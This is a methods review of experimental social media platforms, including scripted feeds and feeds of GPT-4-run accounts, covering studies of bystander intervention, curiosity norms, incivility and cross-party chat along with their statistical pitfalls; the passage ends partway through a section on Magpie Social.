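According to Hoes and colleagues, SocialSim (Agha and colleagues, 2025) also has a single participant but adds direct messages. Agha had earlier used Truman to test safety prompts for teenagers, and private messages matter a great deal for teenagers' online safety.

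Truman looks like the safest choice for a new study of social behaviour. The lab says it occasionally releases updates, and *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (2025), a methods review by 31 researchers, directs readers to the 2023 code. But a recent paper doesn't guarantee that software still runs, so researchers should install a tool and complete a short session on it before designing a study around it.

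Showing posts one at a time, as in the (Mis)information Game experiment, ensures that participants see all of them but also forces attention that a feed would not. In *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (2024), participants had to stay on each post for at least three seconds. They were also told to try to maximise their follower count, which gives everyone a similar motive but perhaps not the one they have at home. In Epstein and Lin's comparison, participants liked 12.1% of posts in the feed, against about 31% in the survey format, which suggests that the format affects likes as well as shares.

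### What isolation gains

Participants on Truman share a script but never interact with each other, so the no-interference assumption holds among them by design. Each person is also an independent unit, so researchers don't lose precision as they would by randomising communities.

One part of the feed, the response to participants' own posts, does vary within a condition. If a treatment makes people post more, they will also receive more scripted likes, which may encourage them to post again. The comparison between conditions is still valid, but the estimated effect includes this feedback.

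A script also lets researchers repeat the experiment exactly, which they can't do on a live platform because the content changes every day. The Cornell Social Media Lab emphasises this advantage in the notes to Truman's original code. New participants may still react differently, particularly to jokes and photos that now seem dated.

Researchers can choose to let participants' behaviour affect what others see. Yourfeed can show real likes from other participants, or divide participants into separate "worlds" in which earlier participants' behaviour determines the order of the feed. Epstein and Lin suggest using ten worlds for each ranking algorithm to measure how the algorithm affects the diversity of what people see. Each world then counts as a single observation, as a community does.

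### Experiments on bystanders to bullying

DiFranzo and Bazarova first used the platform in *Upstanding by Design* (DiFranzo, Taylor and colleagues, 2018). According to Cornell's announcement on Newswise, nearly 300 participants used EatSnap.Love and came across four bullying messages, including "Your life is sad, look at what you eat". The treatment made participants more aware of being seen by giving them information about the size of their audience and notifying them that other users could see when they had read a post.

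The effect of such information was hard to predict. A large audience could discourage people from acting through the *bystander effect*, in which a person is less likely to help when many others are watching, since someone else might do it. But a large audience could also make people feel more observed, which tends to make them more helpful.

In the experiment, participants who got the audience information and notifications were more likely to intervene, mostly by flagging a message. The announcement doesn't report the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether a company would notice the difference on a real site. DiFranzo and colleagues attribute the result to participants feeling watched, then accountable, then personally responsible.

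The evidence for that chain is weaker than the evidence for an effect of the notifications, because researchers randomised the notifications but not the feeling of responsibility. People who feel responsible may also be more conscientious, and conscientious people may flag more bullying whatever the interface looks like. Mediation analysis, the method for estimating such chains, assumes that no such trait explains the link between feeling responsible and flagging. It can also find a chain when the overall difference between the conditions is too small to detect.

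*Accountability and Empathy by Design* (Taylor, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to empathy, using interface cues that encouraged participants to consider the victim's feelings. In *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying*, Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) credit this study with making people more willing to intervene, and the 2018 study with increasing reports of bullying. But they note that both designs mainly promoted indirect intervention, such as flagging, and did little for direct intervention, in which a bystander comforts the victim or confronts the bully in public.

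Qin and colleagues suspected that bystanders lacked the skill and confidence to write a reply, so they tested a tool that would write it for them. Their 90 participants used a custom-built platform with posts that experts had checked. In one condition, participants could pick an emoji to show the tone they wanted, and an AI system then drafted a reply that fit both the emoji and the bullying. In the other, participants wrote their own replies. Those with the tool comforted victims and confronted bullies significantly more often. They also felt more capable of helping and less anxious about it, although some wanted replies that sounded more like themselves.

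With about 45 people in each condition, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger (2.8 × √(2/45) ≈ 0.59). Significant results from studies this small often overstate the true effect. Participants may also have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted (a demand effect), since only the treated participants had a button for answering bullies, which is a fairly strong hint about the study's purpose. The experiment is still a useful advance because it changed how easy it was to reply, whereas earlier ones changed how responsible or sympathetic people felt.

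### What a script leaves out

Qin and colleagues note that bystanders avoid direct intervention partly because they fear a hostile response. Scripted bullies don't argue back, and participants may discover after one comment that nothing happens. They might then confront bullies more freely than they would on Instagram, or they might give up sooner because no victim thanks them. Researchers cannot assume that these two errors cancel out.

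Researchers could script an angry reply to appear after any comment on the bullying post. But the same reply would have to suit both a participant who wrote "leave her alone" and one who wrote "haha, true", so almost nothing specific would work. DesignAI Group's *Truman Agents*, another Cornell platform, lets researchers script some characters fully and have language models write for others.

The lack of real replies also limits which outcomes researchers can study. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that bystanders who intervene reduce victimisation more than half the time. Researchers can use a scripted feed to study what makes people intervene, but not whether intervening works, because the bully's next message is written in advance.

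For the same reason, norms cannot develop. Masur and colleagues could write posts that displayed a norm and study how people responded to it, but the scripted accounts could not adopt a new norm from the participant. On a live platform, one person who defends a victim may encourage others to do the same. An experiment with scripted accounts cannot capture this spread, so it estimates only the effect on the participant.

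### Sampling posts as well as people

Suppose researchers want to know whether people flag insults about a person's body more often than insults about their cooking. They write one of each, and 40% of participants flag the first while 25% flag the second. The subject may explain the 15-percentage-point gap, or the researchers may have happened to write a nastier insult about bodies. With more participants, they could measure the difference between these two insults more precisely, but they still wouldn't know whether people flag one kind of insult more often than the other.

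The solution is to write many insults of each kind and treat them as a sample, as researchers already do with participants. The standard error of the difference is then approximately

√(2σ²/J + s²)

where J is the number of posts per condition, σ is the standard deviation in flagging rates between posts of the same kind, and s is the error that comes from having a limited number of participants. If σ is 10 percentage points, and s is 3 points with 300 participants, the results are as follows. (For simplicity, s doesn't change with the number of posts, though in practice it would be somewhat larger with only one.)

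| Posts per condition | Participants | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 300 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 300 | 4.6 |

Writing twelve more insults of each kind improves the estimate far more than recruiting 2,700 more people. With a single post in each condition, the 15-point gap is only about one standard error. An analysis that ignores the variation between posts would use a standard error of 3 throughout, which would make the same gap five standard errors and look like overwhelming evidence.

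The problem is smaller when both conditions contain the same posts, as in the 2018 experiment. If one of the four bullying messages was especially nasty, participants in both conditions saw it, so its nastiness cancels out when the conditions are compared. But notifications may still work better on some messages than on others. If the effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 5 points, using four messages adds an error of 5/√4 = 2.5 points. Four messages are therefore a tolerable basis for a conclusion about notifications, but a poor one for a conclusion about different types of bullying.

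Researchers usually handle this variation with a *mixed-effects model*. For participant i and post j, a simple version is:

flagᵢⱼ = a + b × treatmentᵢ + personᵢ + postⱼ + (treatmentᵢ × extraⱼ) + errorᵢⱼ

Here b is the average effect of the treatment, personᵢ is participant i's general tendency to flag, postⱼ is how readily people flag post j, and extraⱼ is how far the treatment's effect on post j differs from the average. For a yes-or-no outcome such as flagging, researchers often use a logistic version. The model needs one row for each participant and post pair, but Truman exports one row per participant, so researchers have to build the longer table from the lists of flagged identifiers. They also need a reasonable number of posts, because four are too few to estimate the variation between posts reliably.

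A long feed can tire participants. To avoid this, researchers can write a large pool of posts and show each participant a random selection, say 20 out of 200. Participants in the same condition then see different feeds, but the differences are random and researchers can account for them in the statistical model.

Even 200 posts support conclusions only about the kind of post that researchers sampled. If the same three people wrote them all, the posts probably reflect a similar sense of humour and a similar idea of what bullying looks like. Drawing posts at random from a real archive is better where privacy and copyright allow it. Even then, the experiment tests only one setting. Every insult on EatSnap.Love appears on a site about food, among strangers whom the participant will never meet.

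## Surrounding a single participant with AI-run accounts

The other accounts on Truman are scripted, so they cannot respond to a participant's question. On Spark Social, a phone app developed by researchers at Duke University, a language model writes for the other accounts during the session, so they can reply. In the BBC Science Focus interview *Today's social media is a dumpster fire*, Chris Bail, one of the researchers and the director of Duke's Polarization Lab, says the aim is a platform that any researcher could alter and release through an app store.

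As on Truman, each participant has a private copy of the platform and counts as an independent unit. Researchers also don't have to bring a group online at the same time. For their experiment on curiosity in November 2024, Neubrander and colleagues collected 2,218 submissions in about 23 hours, at a cost of $22,889.

### How Spark Social works

Neubrander and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies, by inviting them to help test a new social media platform. Participants downloaded the app, created a profile and answered a survey in the app. They then had 15 minutes to read, post, comment and react in the feed before a closing survey. They earned $7.50, plus $1 if they correctly answered a question at the end.

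Researchers can use the same downloadable app for many studies. BHV Labs lists its app on the App Store as *Spark-Social* and invites people to try "new customized social media platforms". In the curiosity experiment, two of the three groups used an app that was called "Curio" in its introduction.

Six accounts shared the feed with each participant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, wrote for all of them from these personas:

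| Occupation | Party | Knowledge of climate change | Attitude to climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientist | Democrat | Well-informed | Realistic |
| Vegan student | Democrat | Overconfident | Optimistic |
| Tax accountant | Republican | Reserved | Pessimistic |
| Fitness coach | Republican | Overconfident | Optimistic |
| Master craftsman | Independent | Reserved | Realistic |
| Software developer | Independent | Well-informed | Pessimistic |

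The parties are balanced, but the two overconfident accounts are also the only two optimistic ones, so researchers could not tell which of those traits made participants argue with them.

Every participant started with the same six posts, some with comments. Three more prewritten posts arrived after two, three and five minutes. Meanwhile the model wrote new posts, comments and reactions, and the feeds diverged. Suppose two participants read the craftsman's opening post, which asks whether switching to green energy would be enough. One replies that the answer is nuclear power and the accounts start to argue about reactors, while the other scrolls past and the accounts talk about something else.

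Across the experiment, the AI-run accounts wrote 35,657 posts and 90,661 comments, or about 16 posts and 40 comments for each participant, while participants wrote 2,470 posts and 8,535 comments. By the end of a session, most of the feed was therefore text that no other participant saw and that the researchers had not read beforehand.

### The curiosity experiment

Neubrander and colleagues randomly assigned 2,282 adults to three groups:

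- The control group (773 people) had a conventional interface, with the prompt "What's on your mind?" and a Like button.
- The norms group (740) had the same interface, but its opening instructions introduced "Curio", with a logo based on a question mark, and asked users to "spark curiosity" and ask questions.
- The norms-and-affordances group (769) had the Curio instructions and a changed interface. The prompt became "What are you curious about?", and a "Thought-provoking" button with a lightbulb replaced the Like button.

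All the groups discussed energy, climate and the environment. The accounts had the same instructions throughout, so any systematic difference in what they wrote came from the participants.

| Outcome | Control | Norms | Norms and affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a question mark | 52% | 74.7% | 79% |
| Comments with a question mark | 9.8% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Average curiosity score of posts (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
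| Average curiosity score of comments (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average toxicity score of posts (0 to 1) | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Comments per user | 4.64 | 4.11 | 4.08 |
| Reactions and similar engagements per user | 4.56 | 4.38 | 3.98 |

Posts changed a great deal, while the curiosity expressed in comments did not. Both treated groups commented significantly less than the control group but spent about as much time writing overall and enjoyed the app about as much. Neubrander and colleagues suggest that participants may have switched to fewer, more thoughtful contributions, though they acknowledge that their data cannot rule out a loss of interest.

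Participants rated their intellectual humility in both surveys on six statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", and the ratings did not differ between the groups. The published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.13 points for the difference between two groups, on a scale with a maximum of 30, so an effect of even half a point is unlikely.

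The team registered four predictions before the experiment: more comments and reactions, less toxicity, a better opinion of the app, and more humility. Only the prediction about toxicity received any support, and only for posts. Commenting fell instead of rising. The largest effect by far was a rise in questions, which was not among the four predictions. It is also the least surprising result, since both treated groups had instructions to ask questions.

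### Why the odds ratio is 5.6 and not 2.7

Neubrander and colleagues report that the norms multiplied the odds of a question mark in a post by 5.6. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the raw percentages give odds of 0.52/0.48 = 1.08 in the control group and 0.747/0.253 = 2.95 in the norms group, a ratio of only 2.7. For the norms-and-affordances group, the reported ratio is 7.7 and the ratio from the raw percentages is 3.5.

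The larger figures come from a mixed-effects model like the one for flagging on Truman. For post j by participant i:

log odds of a question markᵢⱼ = a + b₁ × normsᵢ + b₂ × norms and affordancesᵢ + personᵢ

Here personᵢ is the participant's own tendency to ask questions. The estimate of b₁ is 1.73, so the odds ratio for a given person with the norms versus without them is e^1.73, or about 5.6. The figure of 2.7 compares the two groups without accounting for differences between individuals.

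An invented population shows how both can be right. Half of its members rarely ask questions and half usually do, and the norms multiply everyone's odds by 5.6:

| | Control | Norms | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely ask | 16% | 52% | 5.6 |
| People who usually ask | 88% | 98% | 5.6 |
| Everyone together | 52% | 75% | 2.7 |

People who usually ask questions are already near 100%, so multiplying their odds adds only ten percentage points. Averaging percentages across the two halves lowers the overall odds ratio to 2.7, although every individual's ratio is higher. This happens even with perfect random assignment.

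The percentages are more useful to a platform designer who wants to know how many posts will contain questions. The model that produced the figure of 5.6 also had little data for estimating how much participants differ from one another, because those who posted wrote only about 1.4 posts each. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 13.

### Counting the people who wrote nothing

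Only participants who posted have text to score. Random assignment made the three groups alike on average, but those who chose to post may still differ from group to group.

The published totals suggest that the treatment instructions led more people to post. In the control group, 773 people wrote 784 posts, or 1.01 each, but the reported average is 1.38. The figures agree if the average covers only people who posted at least once, which would be about 568 people (784/1.38), or 73% of the group. The same calculation gives 83% in the norms group and 82% in the norms-and-affordances group.

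Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing by the number of participants assigned to each group. Posts with a question mark then rise from 0.53 per participant in the control group to 0.83 and 0.88 in the treated groups, and posts without one fall from 0.49 to 0.28 and 0.23. The main result still holds, though it looks more modest with comments included, because comments with a question mark became slightly rarer per participant. Posts and comments with a question mark together rose from about 0.9 per participant to about 1.2 in both treated groups.

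The toxicity result is less robust. If the extra people who posted wrote nothing offensive and nobody else changed, the average toxicity of posts would still fall by about 12%, because the average would include more harmless posts. The statistical model estimates a fall of only about 10% in the odds. The assumption is extreme, and the raw averages fell by more than 12%, so new posters are unlikely to explain the whole fall. But the experiment doesn't establish that the instructions made anyone write more politely.

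People can also leave before they write anything. During the main study, 3,580 people returned the task on Prolific without completing it, more than submitted it. Many probably gave up when they learned they had to download an app. If they left before random assignment, the results describe a narrower set of people but the comparison between groups is still fair, whereas the groups may no longer be comparable if people left after reading the Curio instructions. Researchers who use an app should report how many people drop out of each group at each step.

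### What changed people's behaviour

The norms group had instructions to ask questions, and its members asked more of them. They may have become more curious, or they may have done what a paying researcher asked. More curious participants would presumably have asked other users more follow-up questions in comments, but they didn't. Neubrander and colleagues offer another explanation for this, that people mostly use comments to answer questions. The accounts asked many questions, so participants had plenty to answer. Still, the pattern fits following instructions at least as well as it fits a change in curiosity.

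A better test would give the control group equally active instructions about something else, such as posting about their own experience. If participants follow those just as readily, the finding mostly shows that people follow instructions. Researchers could also remove the instructions after five minutes and see whether people keep asking questions.

The experiment also provides little evidence about affordances, because it had no fourth group with the new prompt and button but without the Curio instructions. The two treated groups differ by only 4.3 percentage points in question marks, and the difference is not statistically significant. That comparison estimates the effect of the interface on people who have already been instructed to ask questions. The prompt "What are you curious about?" might have a much larger effect by itself, since people without the instructions would have more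 room to change.

The researchers also instructed the AI-run accounts to ask questions in every group, and all nine prewritten posts contain a question. This probably explains why 52% of posts in the control group had a question mark, and Neubrander and colleagues think it may have made their estimates conservative. That is plausible, but the estimates could also be too high. People may be especially likely to follow an instruction to ask questions in a feed where everyone else already does, and might ignore it on a platform full of announcements and jokes.

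The effect of the instructions also includes the accounts' reactions to the participant. Suppose someone in the norms group asks what a heat pump costs. The accounts answer and perhaps ask about the person's house, and the participant replies. Someone in the control group who posts an opinion gets different replies, so ten minutes later the two participants differ in their feeds as well as their instructions. Comparing the groups still gives a valid estimate of the instructions' effect on this platform, but real users might not react as GPT-4 does. They might ignore the question or make fun of it.

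Researchers could test how much these reactions matter by recording feeds from control participants and replaying them to new participants, with and without the instructions. Everyone would see posts from the same recordings, but nobody would reply to the new participants. If the effect were much smaller than in the live version, the accounts' reactions would probably explain part of the live effect.

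The six accounts never received the Curio instructions, so the experiment would estimate only the local effect of the norms, even if the accounts replied exactly as people would.

### Automated text scores as outcomes

Because 11,000 posts and comments are too many to read easily, Neubrander and colleagues used Perspective API, a tool from Jigsaw and Google that scores text for various attributes. A toxicity score of 0.04 means the tool estimates a 4% chance that a reader will find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave the discussion. The curiosity score is the estimated probability that a reader will see the text as an attempt to clarify something or understand another person better.

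Automated scoring is inexpensive, and the same text gets the same score whichever group it comes from, provided that the tool doesn't change. Researchers still need to check that the scores measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity). For example, the tax accountant's scheduled post complains about subsidies for fossil fuel companies, then makes an argument in the form of a question: "Wouldn't ending these be an easy-to-implement solution". Counting question marks would score this as curiosity, and a trained scoring model may partly do the same, since punctuation can change Perspective's scores considerably.

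A consistent error is harmless if it affects all groups equally, but here the treatment directly encouraged the feature that may cause the tool's error. Someone who has just read "What are you curious about?" may begin a post with "I'm curious about" and then state a firm opinion.

Neubrander and colleagues recognised the problem and included the number of question marks in their statistical model. With that adjustment, the norms multiply the odds of the expected curiosity score by 1.57, compared with about 2.2 from the raw averages. But the treatment itself changed the number of question marks, so comparing posts with equal numbers of them means comparing different kinds of people. People in the control group who ask questions do so without instructions and may be naturally curious, whereas many in the norms group ask because the app prompted them to. The figure of 1.57 is some reassurance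 that the score reflects more than punctuation, but not a clean estimate of how much more curious the posts became.

A stronger check would have people rate a random sample of posts from every group without knowing which group each came from. Researchers could then see whether the tool makes the same errors in treated and untreated posts. If it overrates the treated posts, they could use the human ratings to correct the estimate.

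### Making the accounts the treatment

In the curiosity experiment, the accounts followed the same instructions in every group. Researchers can also change how the accounts behave and keep the rest of the platform the same. Allamong, Bail and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions*, varied how uncivilly GPT-4 accounts discussed politics. Participants with the more uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, but they wrote more posts of their own, and their writing contained more profanity and insults. They also rated the opposing party's voters more negatively, while their ratings of their own party's voters did not change.

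This experiment would be very hard to run with a script, since an insulting reply has to refer to what the participant wrote. It also suits the question, because hostile users on live platforms often answer back. The survey results are the easiest to interpret, as every participant can answer a survey. The results on profanity and insults are harder to interpret because incivility discouraged some kinds of writing and encouraged others, so the people who wrote in the uncivil feed may have been more combative from the start. Counting insults per participant assigned to each feed would avoid this problem.

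It is also hard to change an account's tone without changing anything else. A model told to be uncivil may also write shorter posts, take more extreme positions or offer fewer arguments. Participants' dislike of the other party's voters could then be a reaction to extreme views rather than rudeness. Researchers can check by having human raters score the accounts' posts for incivility, extremity and quality of argument. The raters need to see posts from throughout the session, because an account may become more hostile as it responds to a hostile participant.

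The mix of accounts is easier to control than their tone, because researchers can change the party balance by using more accounts from one party. In *The Discomfort of Being Outnumbered Online*, Allamong, Trexler and colleagues (2026) studied discussions in which most of the other accounts supported the opposing party. Outnumbered participants felt less comfortable sharing opinions and rated the platform and its users lower. When a study uses only a handful of accounts, researchers should write several personas for each party and choose among them at random. Otherwise, a single irritating persona could produce the result.

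In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) also placed people among language model accounts and surveyed them before and after. Asking the same questions twice makes an estimate more precise, because researchers can allow for each person's starting point. But it may also reveal the study's purpose to participants, since somebody who has just rated their feelings about the other party will probably notice when the feed fills with angry supporters of that party.

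### Badges and summaries

An experiment can also change how the platform rewards or presents a discussion. In *Designing Social Media to Promote Productive Political Dialogue*, van Loon, Katta and colleagues (2025) had 1,043 Americans spend ten minutes on a platform populated partly by AI-run accounts. In one version, users earned "popular user" badges for receiving many likes, and in the other they earned "open minded" badges for engaging respectfully with opposing views. Participants in the second version used more intellectually humble language and reported more positive emotions.

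Without a version that had no badges, researchers cannot tell whether the open-minded badge improved behaviour or the popularity badge made it worse. The comparison is still relevant to live platforms, where likes are already a form of status. The result also appears to conflict with the curiosity experiment, in which humility did not change. This may be because the two experiments measured humility differently, since people can use humble language for ten minutes to earn a badge without seeing themselves as humbler afterwards.

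*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that added AI-generated summaries to simulated, interactive social media environments. With the summaries, users wrote better comments, and toxicity did not systematically increase. But users also engaged less with the threads, and their comments became more similar in meaning to the summaries.

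Those findings may be connected. If the summary satisfies casual readers, they may leave without commenting, and the average quality of comments will rise even if nobody writes better ones. To distinguish this from a real improvement, researchers could compare the number of good comments per assigned participant with and without the summaries, since that number could fall even while average quality rises.

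The similarity finding needs a baseline, because a comment and a summary of the same thread share vocabulary even if the commenter never saw the summary. The baseline is how closely comments from the control group, which did not see the summary, resemble it. Similarity above that level is evidence that the summary shaped what people wrote, but it does not show whether they copied its phrases or understood the thread better.

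"AI summary" can also mean several treatments. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested both summaries of the main narratives and percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed, in an experiment with 144 participants on simulated threads. Percentages show readers which side is larger, which a prose summary may leave unclear. Designers who want to avoid pressure to side with the majority should not assume that both formats have the same effect.

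### Whether participants believe the accounts are human

Neubrander and colleagues write that participants believe they are interacting with other users, but their evidence for this is weak. Participants had read in the consent form that bots generate some of the content, as on any other social media platform. The listed survey questions cover how engaging, entertaining, toxic, enjoyable and frustrating the app was, but not whether the accounts seemed human.

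People are generally poor at telling language model accounts from human ones, but a participant who can't tell the difference may suspect every account. A scripted account may arouse suspicion by never answering a direct question, while AI-run accounts can seem too eager, for example when six strangers together produce nearly four posts or comments a minute. Researchers can make AI-run accounts seem less eager by adding delays and leaving some of the participant's posts unanswered.

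Suppose insults lower comfort by 10 points on a 100-point scale among people who believe the accounts are human, and by 2 points among people who don't. If 70% believe, the average effect is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points

Removing the doubters and reporting the 10 could bias the comparison, because the treatment may change who doubts. For instance, participants might find rude accounts more convincing because they expect a chatbot to be polite. The believers in the uncivil feed would then differ from the believers in the civil one. Full belief may not be the right target anyway, since users of live platforms also suspect that some accounts are bots.

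Participants' doubt that an account is human can also depend on who the account appears to belong to. In a preregistered experiment by the Polarization Lab, 1,160 respondents judged social media accounts with different visual cues about race, gender and party. People from dominant social groups were more likely to classify members of minority groups as bots, and members of some minority groups were more likely to classify each other as bots. An experiment that randomises an account's apparent race may therefore also change whether participants think they are talking to a person. Varying an account's apparent party could have the same effect, which would matter for experiments on being outnumbered.

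The simplest way to measure whether participants believed the other users were real people is to ask them at the end, before the debriefing. An open question such as "What did you think of the other users?" should come first, because a direct question about bots makes people suspicious in retrospect. Researchers can use the answers to check whether belief differs between groups, but not to determine what the effect would have been if everyone had believed.

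Randomising disclosure gives better evidence of whether doubts about the accounts affect the results. Researchers tell half of each treatment group that a language model writes for the accounts, then compare the treatment's effect with and without that information. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a language model bot widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was AI. This is plausible because an argument can be new and useful whoever makes it. The effect of an insult or a majority's disapproval probably depends more on believing that it comes from people. If disclosure barely changed the effect of an uncivil feed, doubts about the accounts would be a minor concern for that outcome. If disclosure removed most of the effect, researchers would need to know how many undisclosed participants believed the accounts were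 human to interpret the effect measured without disclosure.

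## Letting real participants interact with one another

On Spark Social, a participant who insults another user gets a reply from GPT-4. When several real people share a platform, the reply comes from someone who may feel hurt, laugh it off or retaliate, and researchers can track both people afterwards. The drawback is that each participant becomes part of everyone else's treatment, so the independent unit is again the community rather than the person.

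People who meet repeatedly can also acquire reputations and shared habits. On Magpie Social, a private server for experiments, each user kept one name, such as HappyKangaroo, for three days, so others could remember how that user had behaved. In *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) had 520 American participants discuss 20 political issues over four weeks in six private Reddit communities. Each community had up to 100 members because, as Oswald explains in MPI for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*, small laboratory groups would not have shown how a few users come to dominate a discussion while most stay silent. Participants who received more upvotes than downvotes tended to take part more later, according to the German science news service idw. This correlation doesn't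 show that upvotes increased participation, since good writers may both attract upvotes and enjoy writing.

If researchers control who sees whom, they can also trace how behaviour spreads. *Community Connect Platform* describes software that shows posts only to chosen groups and connects the groups through "bridge users" who belong to more than one. If researchers treat some groups and the groups connected to them also change, compared with the neighbours of untreated groups, the effect could only have spread on the platform through the bridge users.

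### Republicans and Democrats in pairs

Pairs are the easiest groups to arrange. In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) paired Republicans with Democrats on DiscussIt, a phone app they had built for anonymous text conversations.

The survey firm YouGov recruited the participants in early 2020 and asked about their political views. Combs and colleagues then randomly assigned them to a treatment or a control group. The treatment group was offered payment to test a new social media app, in an invitation that seemed unrelated to the survey and didn't mention politics. People who installed the app got a pseudonym, a topic (immigration or gun control) and a partner from the other party, and had a week to write 14 thoughtful replies. Some saw their partner's real party, others saw a label falsely saying that the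 partner belonged to their own party, and the rest saw no label. The control group wrote an essay responding to the same prompts. Several days after the chats, everyone received a survey that was presented as being about health but repeated the political questions.

The analysis covered 1,419 people. The outcome combined 21 measures of their positions on the issue and their feelings about the two parties, and positive effects mean less polarisation.

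| Compared with the essay group | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.41 |
| Partner's party shown correctly | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| Partner's party shown incorrectly | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.48 |
| Partner's party not shown | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| Republicans only | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Democrats only | 0.09 | −0.16 to 0.33 |

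These are effects on compliers, whom Combs and colleagues defined as people who installed the app and completed at least ten exchanges. Simply comparing compliers with essay writers would be misleading, because people who keep talking to a political opponent for a week may be unusually tolerant. In its simplest form, the method they used instead is:

effect on compliers = (average change in the invited group − average change in the essay group) / share of the invited group who complied

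If the difference between the groups were 0.12 standard deviations and 60% complied, the effect on compliers would be 0.12/0.6 = 0.20. This assumes that the invitation had no effect on people who fell short of ten exchanges. But someone who stopped after eight may have softened too, and dividing by 0.6 would then attribute that change to the compliers and overstate the effect. The plain comparison of everyone invited with everyone in the essay group doesn't depend on this assumption, and it gave the same pattern of statistically significant results.

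It is less clear what caused the effect. The essay writers thought about the issue but talked to nobody, so the benefit could come from contact with an opponent or from a week of friendly messages with a stranger. A group who chatted with members of their own party would have helped to separate these explanations. The falsely labelled chats can't, because the partner still argued from the other side.

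The chats' effects on Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), although the table seems to show that the chats reduced polarisation only among Republicans. Combs and colleagues also warn that their samples were too small for precise comparisons between the labels. People who became less polarised tended to have partners who were more civil, especially early in the conversation. The researchers didn't randomise civility, though, and a friendly participant may bring out civility in a partner.

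Lacko and Prošek reanalysed the data in 2025. According to FORRT's *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, an entry in an atlas of replications, they reproduced the calculations, but their Bayesian analysis favoured only two of the results over no effect. Such analyses depend on which effect sizes the analyst considers plausible beforehand, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it does suggest that the evidence is modest, as the wide intervals already imply.

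### Getting a group together and keeping it

Recruitment was difficult even for pairs. Of the 7,074 people who consented to the DiscussIt study, 22% completed it. Younger, more educated and more politically knowledgeable people were more willing to take part. People who will install an unknown app to talk to strangers may react differently to them than most social media users would.

Unlike pairs who have a week to reply, participants in a live discussion must be online at the same time, so researchers usually start by gathering them in one place. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform, built mainly at Google DeepMind, for live text discussions and group tasks. Participants start in a lobby, where they read instructions and answer questions on their own. Experimenters can then move them into groups based on when they arrived or how they answered,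 for instance to mix opposing views. The platform removes anyone still without a group after a time limit.

VIRENA, the University of Zurich platform, has a waiting room that shows how many people have arrived. Hoes and colleagues start a session when the room is full, or when time runs out if enough people have come. The software assigns the whole group to a condition only at that point, so the condition cannot affect who gives up waiting. If researchers assigned people to conditions first and one condition needed larger groups, its participants would wait longer, and impatient people would drop out mainly from that condition.

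Larger groups are also more likely to lose a member. If each person has a 90% chance of staying to the end, independently of the others, a group of four stays complete 66% of the time (0.9⁴), a group of eight 43% and a group of twenty 12%. Researchers who need complete groups must therefore either keep them small or discard many incomplete ones.

The first person on a new platform finds an empty feed and may leave before anyone else posts. Researchers can fill the feed with scripted posts. VIRENA lets them backdate posts to before the session, set a starting number of likes, and edit comments drafted by AI agents. But early posts also show newcomers what behaviour is normal, so every condition should start with the same posts unless the starting content is the treatment.

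Researchers can also pay or require people to post. Magpie's participants had to spend at least 30 minutes a day on the platform and write at least one post or reply. This keeps the feed active but makes the amount of activity a poor outcome measure. It may also change who posts. In the Reddit experiment, payments made participation more equal, according to TU Dresden's *New Paper* (2025). A study that pays everyone to post could therefore fail to reproduce the domination by a few users that makes many live platforms unpleasant.

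Dropout is a more serious problem in groups than in studies of one person at a time. When someone leaves a group of four, the researchers lose that person's answers and the conversation changes for the other three. If a hostile condition drives more people away, its groups also become smaller. Discarding incomplete groups would make the problem worse, because the hostile groups that stayed complete would probably have unusually patient members. Researchers should keep every assigned group in the main analysis and follow up the people who left.

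Software can reduce dropout but not eliminate it. Experimenters on Deliberate Lab can see who is inactive, send an attention check, and remove or replace someone during a session. Over twelve months they sent 527 checks, of which participants passed 395, and removed participants 393 times. A replacement keeps the group at full size but hasn't seen the earlier conversation, so replacements can create a difference between conditions if one condition needs more of them than another.

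Real people may also threaten one another or reveal private information. Combs and colleagues had staff to moderate the chats, and let participants block or report a partner. But moderation can distort the results. If moderators delete insults, the remaining text may not show that a treatment provoked more of them. Researchers should store every post when it is submitted, and count the deleted ones. Moderators should follow the same rules in every condition. Ideally, they should not know which condition they are watching, because they will probably find more trouble where they expect it.

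### Magpie Social and the problem of few groups

For *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) built Magpie Social to study covert political campaigns. It ran on Mastodon, free software for hosting a social network, and the researchers cut their server off from all others. Participants could post, reply, repost, favourite, mute and block, and saw everyone's posts, newest first.

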